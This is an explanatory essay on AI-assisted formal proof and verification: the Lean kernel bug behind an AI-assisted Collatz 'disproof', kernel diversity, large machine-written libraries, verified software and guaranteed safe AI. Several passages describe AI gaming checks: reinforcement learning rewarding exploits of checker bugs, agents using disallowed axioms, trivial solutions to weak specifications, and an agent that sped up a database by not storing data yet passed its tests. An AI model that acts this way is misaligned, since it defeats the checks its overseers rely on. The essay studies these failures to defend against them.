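The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and Lean accepted it.

The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains why the kernel accepted it. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of object that a user defines by listing the ways to build one. For example, a family tree could be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This type is nested because its definition uses it inside another type, the list. The kernel handles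 a nested type by generating an auxiliary type.

A parameter of the outer type is called a phantom if none of the type's contents mention it. Phantom parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could supply an ill-formed expression as a phantom parameter and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any other statement can then be proved. For example, if 0 = 1, then 4 = 4 + 0 = 4 + 1 = 5.

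Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug on 28 July. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour later.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the phantom parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked out one component of an object, nanoda didn't verify the name of the object's type. Kumar's disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a place the official kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

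Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* reports that the flaw affected every version of Lean before 4.32.2 and one later test release. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel. Lean's release notes (2026) recommended that anyone who might receive malicious proofs also update nanoda, because proofs exploiting the bug could get past comparator.

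None of this gives much reason to doubt Mathlib. The bug could be reached only through a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. In ordinary use, the elaborator catches the ill-formed expression first. But a coding agent can write metaprograms, and it may try anything that gets its proof accepted. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions whatever their source. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker could also write compiled files directly.

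### Why rare mistakes matter

Suppose 1 proof attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1 in every 1,000 incorrect ones. Out of a million attempts, it accepts all 1,000 correct ones and 999 of the 999,000 incorrect ones. About half of the accepted proofs are therefore wrong, even though the checker classified 99.9% of the attempts correctly.

More generally, if a proportion p of attempts are correct and the checker accepts a proportion f of the bad ones, then

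```
share of accepted proofs that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)
```

The share of accepted proofs that are wrong rises as problems get harder. If only 1 attempt in 100,000 is correct and f stays at 1 in 1,000, about 99% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the statement is false, p is zero and every accepted proof is wrong.

Lean's kernel is far better than this at catching ordinary mistakes. A proof that is wrong by accident would almost never contain a metaprogram with an ill-formed phantom parameter. But training and search favour whatever the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit such a flaw.

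On a hard problem, a model might find a real proof once in 10,000 attempts and a bug in the checker once in 1,000. Reinforcement learning rewards both equally, so ten out of every eleven rewards make the model more likely to exploit the bug. The exploit also transfers much better, because a proof of `False` works on every problem in the training set, while a good argument about prime numbers may help with only a few similar theorems. Training can therefore turn a bug the model rarely hit into its usual method.

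A kernel bug does more harm in a library. If it lets in one false theorem, any later proof that imports the theorem can reach any conclusion, even though each later step is valid. Someone then has to fix the kernel and rerun it on the whole library.

Kumar's disproof shows that models can now help produce such exploits, though not that a model learned to cheat during training. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying this was "going to keep happening". Three days before Kumar published, Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more.

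### Using several kernels

In the example with a million attempts, suppose a second checker has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first one's. About one of the 999 bad proofs that pass the first checker also passes the second, so about 1 accepted proof in 1,000 is wrong. If half of those 999 also pass the second checker, about 500 bad proofs get through, and a third of the accepted proofs are wrong.

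Separate kernels therefore help most when their developers make different mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a kernel for Lean written in Lean itself, pointed out that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that an error was possible. The developer is unlikely to have written a test for such a bug. But the *Lean4Lean* kernel's treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel, so it had the same bug that Kumar's disproof exploited.

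When someone is looking for a proof that exploits bugs in both kernels, the failures aren't independent even if the bugs are unrelated, so the calculation above is too optimistic. Finding two bugs that a single proof can exploit is still harder than finding one, and the attack stops working once either kernel is repaired.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that the extra checking is worth much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of the bugs Selsam had found. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson may still have been right about the historical record. But nanoda's success in catching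 them is good evidence that a second kernel would stop many attacks.

Paulson's preferred remedy is a smaller kernel. Isabelle builds nested types and recursive functions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in building them can't introduce a contradiction. He compares the work to breaking rocks. His argument is persuasive for the Collatz case, since the faulty code handled the kind of feature that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel.

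Lean's developers are adding kernels and trying to simplify them. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four extra kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof, which shows that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory and so cannot contain a proof of `False`. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

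The consistency proof relies on the set theory being consistent and on the official Lean kernel having checked the proof correctly. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both versions in the same way, which is unlikely.

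### How large the libraries are

Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, written by over 700 contributors since 2017 (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Several machine-written projects are already larger.

| Library | Lines of Lean | How it was written | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | People, with human review | General library |
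| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million | AI, with other AIs as reviewers | General library |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | Claude, in 11 days | One theorem |
| Stacks Project | About 16 million | Axiom's agents | Library for algebraic geometry |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | Axiom's agents, in 24 days | One theorem |

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the Lean version of this one theorem contains 2.05 million declarations. That is about five times as many as Mathlib has.

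Readers can find out what Axiom proved without reading 43 million lines. The theorem's statement is in a Tau Ceti file that imports over 250,000 lines, but only about 5,600 lines of definitions affect what the statement means. If those definitions are right, and the kernel and axioms are sound, a reader can ignore the rest. A longer proof gives computers much more to check, but people have almost nothing extra to read.

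That computing burden is becoming a problem. De Moura wrote in October that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to developments of this size, and he has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. The largest machine-written proofs could be the hardest to check independently, even though independent checking matters most for them. The quick independent check of the Riemann hypothesis proof shows some progress since then.

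Line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics a library contains. Hales reports that the company Math, Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and later pruning reduced this to about 200,000. The Riemann hypothesis proof shrank far more when Claude rewrote it. Rewriting may therefore remove much of the bulk in machine-written proofs, at least when someone thinks it is worth paying for.

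### Keeping a library working

A theorem doesn't go out of date as XCON's rules did, but the code that proves it can. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, tested the 26 Lean files behind its pages and found that two no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. In the other files, Lean now listed an extra axiom for eight theorems, because the new release proves a basic fact about numbers differently. The theorems meant the same as before, but the website's descriptions of them were now wrong.

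A maintainer can avoid this by keeping the old version of Lean. The proofs then stay valid, but they become difficult to combine with newer work, and the old version may contain kernel bugs that have since been fixed.

Formal proofs have one big advantage over XCON's rules. If someone changes a definition in Lean, recompiling the library shows every proof that no longer works, and an agent can then try to repair the broken proofs one by one. XCON's engineers had to trace the effects of a change themselves. The danger in Lean is that a proof can still compile after a definition changes, even though its theorem no longer means what people expect.

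### Knowledge or bulk

Duplication can make a library less useful as it grows. Suppose one agent defines an even number as twice some whole number, while another defines it as a number that leaves no remainder when divided by 2:

```
def EvenA (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def EvenB (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 2 = 0
```

Both definitions are correct, but Lean can't apply a theorem about `EvenA` directly to `EvenB`. Someone first has to prove the definitions equivalent, which is easy here but could take months for an advanced concept. If nobody does, agents will prove the same theorems twice, and each new prover will have more near-identical results to search through.

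Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, fear that a rush to formalise everything will produce libraries nobody uses. They are experienced Lean users and broadly optimistic about AI. Their main example is a sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions, which Math, Inc. formalised in February while another team was still working on it. The other team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value as code.

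They go further and argue that a bad formalization is worse than none, partly because it could discourage people from doing the work properly. The sphere-packing case only partly supports this, because the team lost time on the bad code but then threw it away and carried on. The harm would be greater if funders or journals treated a theorem as finished once any Lean proof existed.

The proposals in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) include relying on human-managed libraries, avoiding duplication, stating theorems in general form and reviewing additions publicly. The paper also calls for contributors to meet these standards from the start instead of promising to fix bad code later. It still estimates that most of mathematics could be formalised within three years.

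Other mathematicians have had better experiences. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that AI wrote extremely poor Lean code in February 2026 but says it improved dramatically over the next nine months. Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a reusable library for Banach lattices, a topic in mathematical analysis. He had the core theory in place within two months and then taught others to contribute. More than a dozen people in their field have now verified papers in Lean. Their community is small and has a maintainer who cares about quality, so its success may not carry over to a library that thousands of agents write at once.

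A proof can also be useful without being reusable. Taylor treats verified parts of a long paper as checkpoints, which let the researchers take more risks with the rest. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor accept untidy code for such one-off checks but consider quality essential for a library.

Buzzard wrote that the Fermat formalization told mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, because nobody seriously doubted the result. Axiom's formalization of the classification produced useful knowledge even if nobody ever imports the code, because its agents found 34 significant places where they had to depart from the published proof. The most serious departure came from a problem with a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which forced the agents to use a different argument.

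Axiom designed its Lean version of the Stacks Project for reuse. The Stacks Project is a 7,500-page online reference work whose entries have permanent tags. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that each Lean declaration links to a tagged entry, so a mathematician can look up what a formal definition is supposed to mean. The library came out only in November, so it is too early to know how many people or agents will build on it.

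Some duplication between independent libraries can be worthwhile. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. If someone proved that these are the same groups as the ones in Tau Ceti, a mistake in one library's definitions would go unnoticed only if the other library had a matching mistake. This would check the definitions in roughly the way a second kernel checks proofs.

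Whether a library holds usable knowledge also depends on who uses it. Mathematicians want short proofs and general concepts partly because they have to read them. An AI prover may be able to use a messier library if it can find the right theorem quickly. Researchers could test this by giving a prover new problems with and without the library, using the same total compute each time. If the prover doesn't solve more of them with the library, the extra millions of lines aren't useful for that purpose.

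Human understanding is a separate goal that more checking won't achieve. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself. Buzzard is continuing his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for a similar reason. He has £1 million over five years to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore a more modern proof. Anthropic's 13 million lines don't provide either of these.

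## Specifying and proving properties of software and physical systems

Software is the easiest place to apply these methods outside mathematics, because a program is already a formal object. Proving a program correct means proving a theorem about what it does, so a language model can search for the proof and a kernel can check it. But almost every program needs a new specification, a formal statement of what it must do, whereas mathematicians usually work on theorems that someone has already stated.

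### Proving that a sorting program works

A specification usually has a precondition, which the program's input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes. The standard notation is {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before program C runs, Q is true afterwards. A program that finds the smallest number in a list needs the precondition that the list isn't empty, but a sorting program needs none, since any list of numbers can be sorted.

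The postcondition for sorting has to say that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If it required only ascending order, a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. If it also required the output to be as long as the input, the program could still turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. Even if the output also had to contain every number in the input and no others, the program could turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2.

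This program meets the full specification:

```
done := empty list
rest := the input
while rest is not empty:
    remove the first number, x, from rest
    insert x into done, just before the first number larger than x
        (or at the end, if there is none)
return done
```

Given `[3, 1, 2]`, the program builds `done` as `[3]`, then `[1, 3]`, then `[1, 2, 3]`. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so the proof can't check each one. Instead, it uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that `done` is in ascending order, and that `done` and `rest` together contain exactly the numbers in the input.

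At the start, `done` is empty and `rest` is the whole input, so the invariant is true. Each pass moves one number from `rest` to its sorted position in `done`, so the invariant remains true. The loop has to end because `rest` gets shorter every time. When it ends, `rest` is empty, so `done` contains all the input's numbers in ascending order.

In Dafny and Verus, two systems for writing verified programs, the programmer writes the conditions and invariants alongside the code, and a solver tries to complete the proof. The solver often fails. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users then have to add more invariants and intermediate claims, which requires knowledge of logic that most software developers don't have. In Lean, people or models write the proof with tactics, as they do in mathematics.

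### What verified software used to cost

The best-known example from before AI is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and each person verified fewer than two lines of code per working day. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

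Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, recalls that seL4 and other verified components held up when expert testers repeatedly attacked real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter. Few projects could afford verification, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make it much cheaper by writing the proofs.

### How often models succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine language models on writing verified code. For each task, the model was given a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. The model usually had five attempts and was given the error messages from earlier ones. Most tasks needed a single function and under 100 lines of code.

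Together, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. People usually quote these combined figures, but the best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

The differences don't show that Lean is a worse language for verified software. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on Lean mostly for mathematics. Their software also gave the model the state of its proof only five times per task, whereas a person sees it constantly. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a new feature for reasoning about programs, and the models solved only 7.6% of those. Without those tasks, the combined Lean success rate would be about 33%.

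Some of the solved tasks also had flawed specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals, so about a quarter of the sampled tasks differed from the intended ones. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution, much like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

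*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested coding agents on 100 Lean tasks from VeriSoftBench, a collection of proofs about existing code from real verification projects. Agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of them. The software around the model made a large difference. With the same special tools and a low effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in one coding program and at most 70 in another. One set-up using Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 after excluding proofs that relied on disallowed axioms.

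The other test, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 43 whole software projects with fixed specifications. For each project, the agent had to write all the code and prove every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, or 63%. The scoring is strict, because a project has 63 specifications on average and fails if even one is unproved. But on the hardest projects, the best agent proved none of the specifications. Agents working on those projects tried to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas, and their changes to one part of the code broke proofs in others.

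| Language | Year | What the model had to write | Best single result | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2025 | Missing annotations for existing code | 89% | 96% |
| Dafny | 2025 | One function and its proof, usually | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2025 | One function and its proof, usually | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2025 | One function and its proof, usually | 18% | 27% |
| Lean | 2026 | Proofs about existing code (100 tasks) | 100% | 100% |
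| Lean | 2026 | Whole projects with proofs | 63% | Up to 77% |

*Vero* also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code violated it. These proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but they can only catch specifications that demand too much or the wrong thing. The first sorting specification would pass, because any correct sorting program satisfies it.

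### Proofs about software in use

Existing software seldom has a formal specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem found an easy source of specifications in the fuzz tests that developers already run. These tests feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and check for crashes. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests.

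OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software turned each fuzz test into a specification, which Claude then proved for every input up to 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, or roughly 33 lines per machine instruction in a typical program. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, which is the best evidence that the work was useful.

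EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs concern only whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An image reader that always returned a blank picture could pass, unless its fuzz test checked the picture. The proofs also apply to a model of Linux running on RISC-V chips, which most servers and laptops don't use. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the more complicated design in most PCs. Proofs about compiled code have the advantage that nobody has to trust the compiler.

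An older program can also serve as a specification. Fonseca describes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* how Harmonic's agent Aristotle proved that a faster version of a C library for large numbers was equivalent to the original. The proof rules out new mistakes, but any mistakes in the original remain in the faster version.

### De Moura's verified stack

Software runs in layers, so a verified application can still fail because of a bug in the compiler or cryptography beneath it. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) proposed rebuilding the important layers, such as cryptography, compilers, parsers and storage, as a verified software stack in which each layer has its own proof. He argued that cost had always been the obstacle and that AI was removing it.

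De Moura returned to the idea in an October 2026 interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026). He said that Lean would soon have a third verified proof checker, the component at the bottom of the stack.

Parts of the layers above already exist. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers are verifying parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptography library, with AI helping to write the proofs and experts responsible for the important specifications. Amazon's Cedar decides whether a user may do something, such as open a file. *Lean* (de Moura) lists some of the properties proved about it, including that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it, and allows a request only if at least one rule permits it. These proofs are about a Lean model of Cedar, so they apply to its Rust code only if the two behave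 the same way.

Lorica's main example is lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central specification is

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

which says that nobody loses data by compressing it. AI Engineer (2026) puts the proof at 32,000 lines. The specification is short enough for anyone to read, but a program that leaves the data unchanged would satisfy it too. The developers therefore also measure speed and size. Coding agents try one optimisation after another, and keep only changes that improve the measurements and still have a valid proof. In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust program, though other programs were faster still and lean-zip used more memory.

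De Moura told Lorica that proofs act as guardrails, letting AI attempt optimisations that would make engineers nervous. Lorica's counterexample is an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet passed every test. A proof would have stopped it only if the specification had required the database to store data.

lean-zip is a clearer example of a standalone program than any of the mathematical proofs. It runs without the language model, and its guarantee still holds. But it only compresses data, so it is far from a general reasoner.

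Critics of the current enthusiasm mostly accept the proofs but question what people infer from them. Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a few prompts to have Claude formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) calls the result good news but points out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. In their experience, the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) agrees that AI has made verification mainstream, but Keles says that hearing a system is "formally verified" still doesn't give him much confidence in it. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) says people still have a reason to want proofs, because they understand less and less of the code that agents write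 for them.

### A safe controller that crashes

A proof about software relies on a model of the computer, and that model can be very accurate because engineers design processors to follow written rules. A wet road is harder to model accurately because it wasn't designed to follow rules. Suppose a driverless shuttle is heading for a barrier at 10 metres per second. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A sensor measures the distance ten times a second, so the shuttle travels 1 metre between readings. The controller therefore brakes at the first reading of 11 metres or less.

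We can easily prove that the shuttle stops in time if its first reading is above 11 metres. The last reading before braking must also have been above 11 metres. The shuttle travels only 1 metre between that reading and braking, so it has more than 10 metres left, which is enough to stop.

The proof assumes that each reading is the true distance at that moment. Suppose the sensor's software smooths out noise, which makes it report the distance from 0.3 seconds earlier. Every reading is then 3 metres too high. The controller may not brake until the barrier is about 7 metres away, and the shuttle would then hit it at about √(100 − 2 × 5 × 7) ≈ 5.5 metres per second. Lean would still accept the proof, because every step follows from the assumptions.

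An engineer who discovers the delay can assume that readings are up to 3 metres too high and make the shuttle brake at a reading of 14 metres, which leaves it at least 11 metres to stop. The new proof still doesn't protect the shuttle on a wet day, when the brakes slow it by only 4 metres per second every second and it needs 12.5 metres. Each repair relies on a new claim about the world that someone has to check by measurement. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise warns that a world model that predicts well is not necessarily safe to use. An error in the observations can lead to an unsafe decision, as it did here.

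Real systems are also harder to reason about than the shuttle. Ammann lists complications including continuous motion, random events and controllers that are neural networks. Proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. An alternative is to search for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, a bit like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so AI can search for it and a small trusted program can check it.

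### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to AI itself. The approach needs three components. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification.

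For the shuttle, the world model would cover its motion, brakes and sensor, and the specification might be that the chance of a collision is below one in a million per trip. An AI system could propose any controller, but the shuttle would use only one with a guarantee that the verifier accepted. Ideally, nobody would have to trust the AI system that designed the controller.

The most obvious objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. The proposal's partial answer is that a world model only has to describe the effects that matter to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible. For example, the model could allow the brakes to slow a car by anywhere from 4 to 6 metres per second every second, instead of assuming they always manage 5, so that the guarantee also covers wet days. A developer can also require the guarantee to hold for several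 world models, so that only one of them needs to be right.

However, a cautious range may make the shuttle too slow to be useful. If the model has to allow for ice, and the brakes might slow the shuttle by only 1 metre per second every second, the shuttle needs 50 metres to stop. A cautious range also doesn't protect against something the modeller never thought of, like the delay in the sensor.

Ammann proposes handling unexpected problems by checking the model while the system runs. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions, and a backup controller can take over if they disagree. This would help with the shuttle's brakes, since the readings would show it slowing down less than expected. But the monitor would reveal the delayed sensor only once the shuttle starts braking, which is too late. While the shuttle moves at a steady speed, the delayed readings fall by 1 metre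 every tenth of a second, exactly as the model predicts.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it at the same time, measuring the error between the two. This would help keep a proof about the symbolic version relevant to the learned model, but someone would still need to find out how much the learned model differs from the world.

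Specifications get harder too. A collision is easy to define, but "does no serious harm" covers a huge range of outcomes, and people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann treats this partly as a political problem, and wants ways for the people affected to discuss and combine their preferences. She also concedes that the approach depends on AI more than the ideal suggests. Her programme assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, but how much they can help depends on how reliable they are. A kernel can reject a bad proof from an unreliable agent, but it can't detect that the agent has left the sensor delay out of the world model.

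### What became of the UK programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as director. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and specifications, specialised machine learning to use the tools, and applications in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals against formal guarantees.

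ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would fund none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

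The gatekeeper is no longer a central aim either. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. It now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

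The planned tools are still ambitious. One is a common language for world models that can combine, for example, a model of an electrical circuit with a model of uncertain demand for power. Another is a database that accepts a new statement only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents can build on one another's work. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's evidence that verified systems can withstand attack still came from the earlier American project that tested seL4.

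ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because other developers were making faster progress on the same skills, so the cancellation is not evidence against guaranteed safe AI. The move to cybersecurity matters more for judging the approach. A firewall is software with a fairly clear specification, so even a complete success would not test the hardest part of the 2024 proposal, which is writing a world model that includes everything important about a physical system.

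## Learning models of the world as programs

A proof about a shuttle or a power grid depends on a world model, and so far people have had to write most of that model. A coding agent can also try to learn one by acting in an environment, recording what happens, and writing a program that reproduces the record. This program, called a code world model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A person can read and edit it, and a planner can run it thousands of times without acting in the real environment.

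### Working out the rules of a small grid

Suppose an agent controls the player in this grid and knows only that it wins by reaching the green square:

```
         column 1   column 2   column 3   column 4
row 1    player     empty      red        green
row 2    empty      yellow     empty      black
```

The agent moves the player right, into column 2. It tries to move right again, but the player stays put. A program that fits both observations is "move one square in the chosen direction, unless that square is red". Using this program, a planner finds a four-move route to the green square: down, right, right, up. The agent starts following the route and compares the program's prediction for each move with the result.

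| Move | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Player stands on the yellow square | As predicted |
| Right | Player moves on and the yellow square reappears | Player moves on, but the yellow square has gone |
| Right | Player stands on the black square | Player stays put |

After each mismatch, the agent repairs the program. Yellow squares now vanish when the player steps on them, and black squares block the way. With these rules the planner finds no route, because the green square's only neighbours are red and black. The level must be winnable, so at least one rule is wrong. The agent tries the red square again, this time from below, and the player moves onto it.

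The easiest repair is to delete the rule about red squares. That explains the latest move but contradicts the second one, when the red square stopped the player. Replaying the whole record through the new program exposes the contradiction. This version passes:

```
look at the next square in the chosen direction
if it is black: stay
if it is red and the player has not taken the yellow square: stay
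otherwise: move there
if the new square is yellow: remove it and remember that the player took it
```

The planner now finds that one move to the right wins.

The program needs a memory because nothing on the screen shows that the player has taken the yellow square. In general, a code world model P works like this:

```
(predicted next observation, new memory) = P(memory, observation, action)
```

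P is consistent with the record if all its predictions match what happened, but it can still be wrong. Red squares might block only a player coming from the left, or they might open after five moves. Both rules fit every observation so far, and both could fail on the next level.

### From known rules to unknown games

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis published in 2024, worked much like this in grid worlds and simple planning tasks. It accepted a program only if the program matched the recorded experience and predicted that some plan would earn a reward. The same reasoning sent the agent back to the red square. WorldCoder needed far less experience than reinforcement learning with a neural network.

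In the same year, Nicola Dainese and colleagues used a tree search to decide which programs to extend or repair. The language model wrote, improved and fixed programs using feedback from unit tests and recorded play, as *ProDVI* (2026) describes.

Later work showed that this can be cheap when the rules are already known. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model received the rules of Connect Four and some sample play, and wrote a program that predicted every tested move correctly. A search using the program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves. All the experiments together cost about $2. But only the winning side used search, so the result mainly shows the value of having an exact model to search. Accurate prediction also isn't always enough for good play, because a program could be right about 999 moves in 1,000 and wrong only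 about the one that wins.

Discovering the rules is harder. Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a coloured grid of 64 by 64 squares and offers up to seven actions. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) gives language models tools for each stage of the process above: files for the program, a replay test, a planner, and software that carries out a plan one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with these tools, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. It scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could also write and run programs but had no set procedure.

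The team then removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of the whole record | 62.3% |
| No planner | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check after each move | 52.4% |

In one game, the version without replay changed how it identified the active piece. This improved predictions on the current level, but agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. This is the same mistake as deleting the rule about red squares. In another game, the version that wrote its rules in prose kept re-analyzing how the pieces connected, and took 1,219 actions on a level that the full system completed in 279.

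Programs also helped with long-term memory. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect. Using Schema, GPT-6 Astra learned around action 2,600 that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, the model entered a new ice maze, added the layout to its program, and found a 38-action route to the gem. Every move matched the program's prediction. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while the notes kept by a version that used prose had 6,133.

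### Does it have to be a program?

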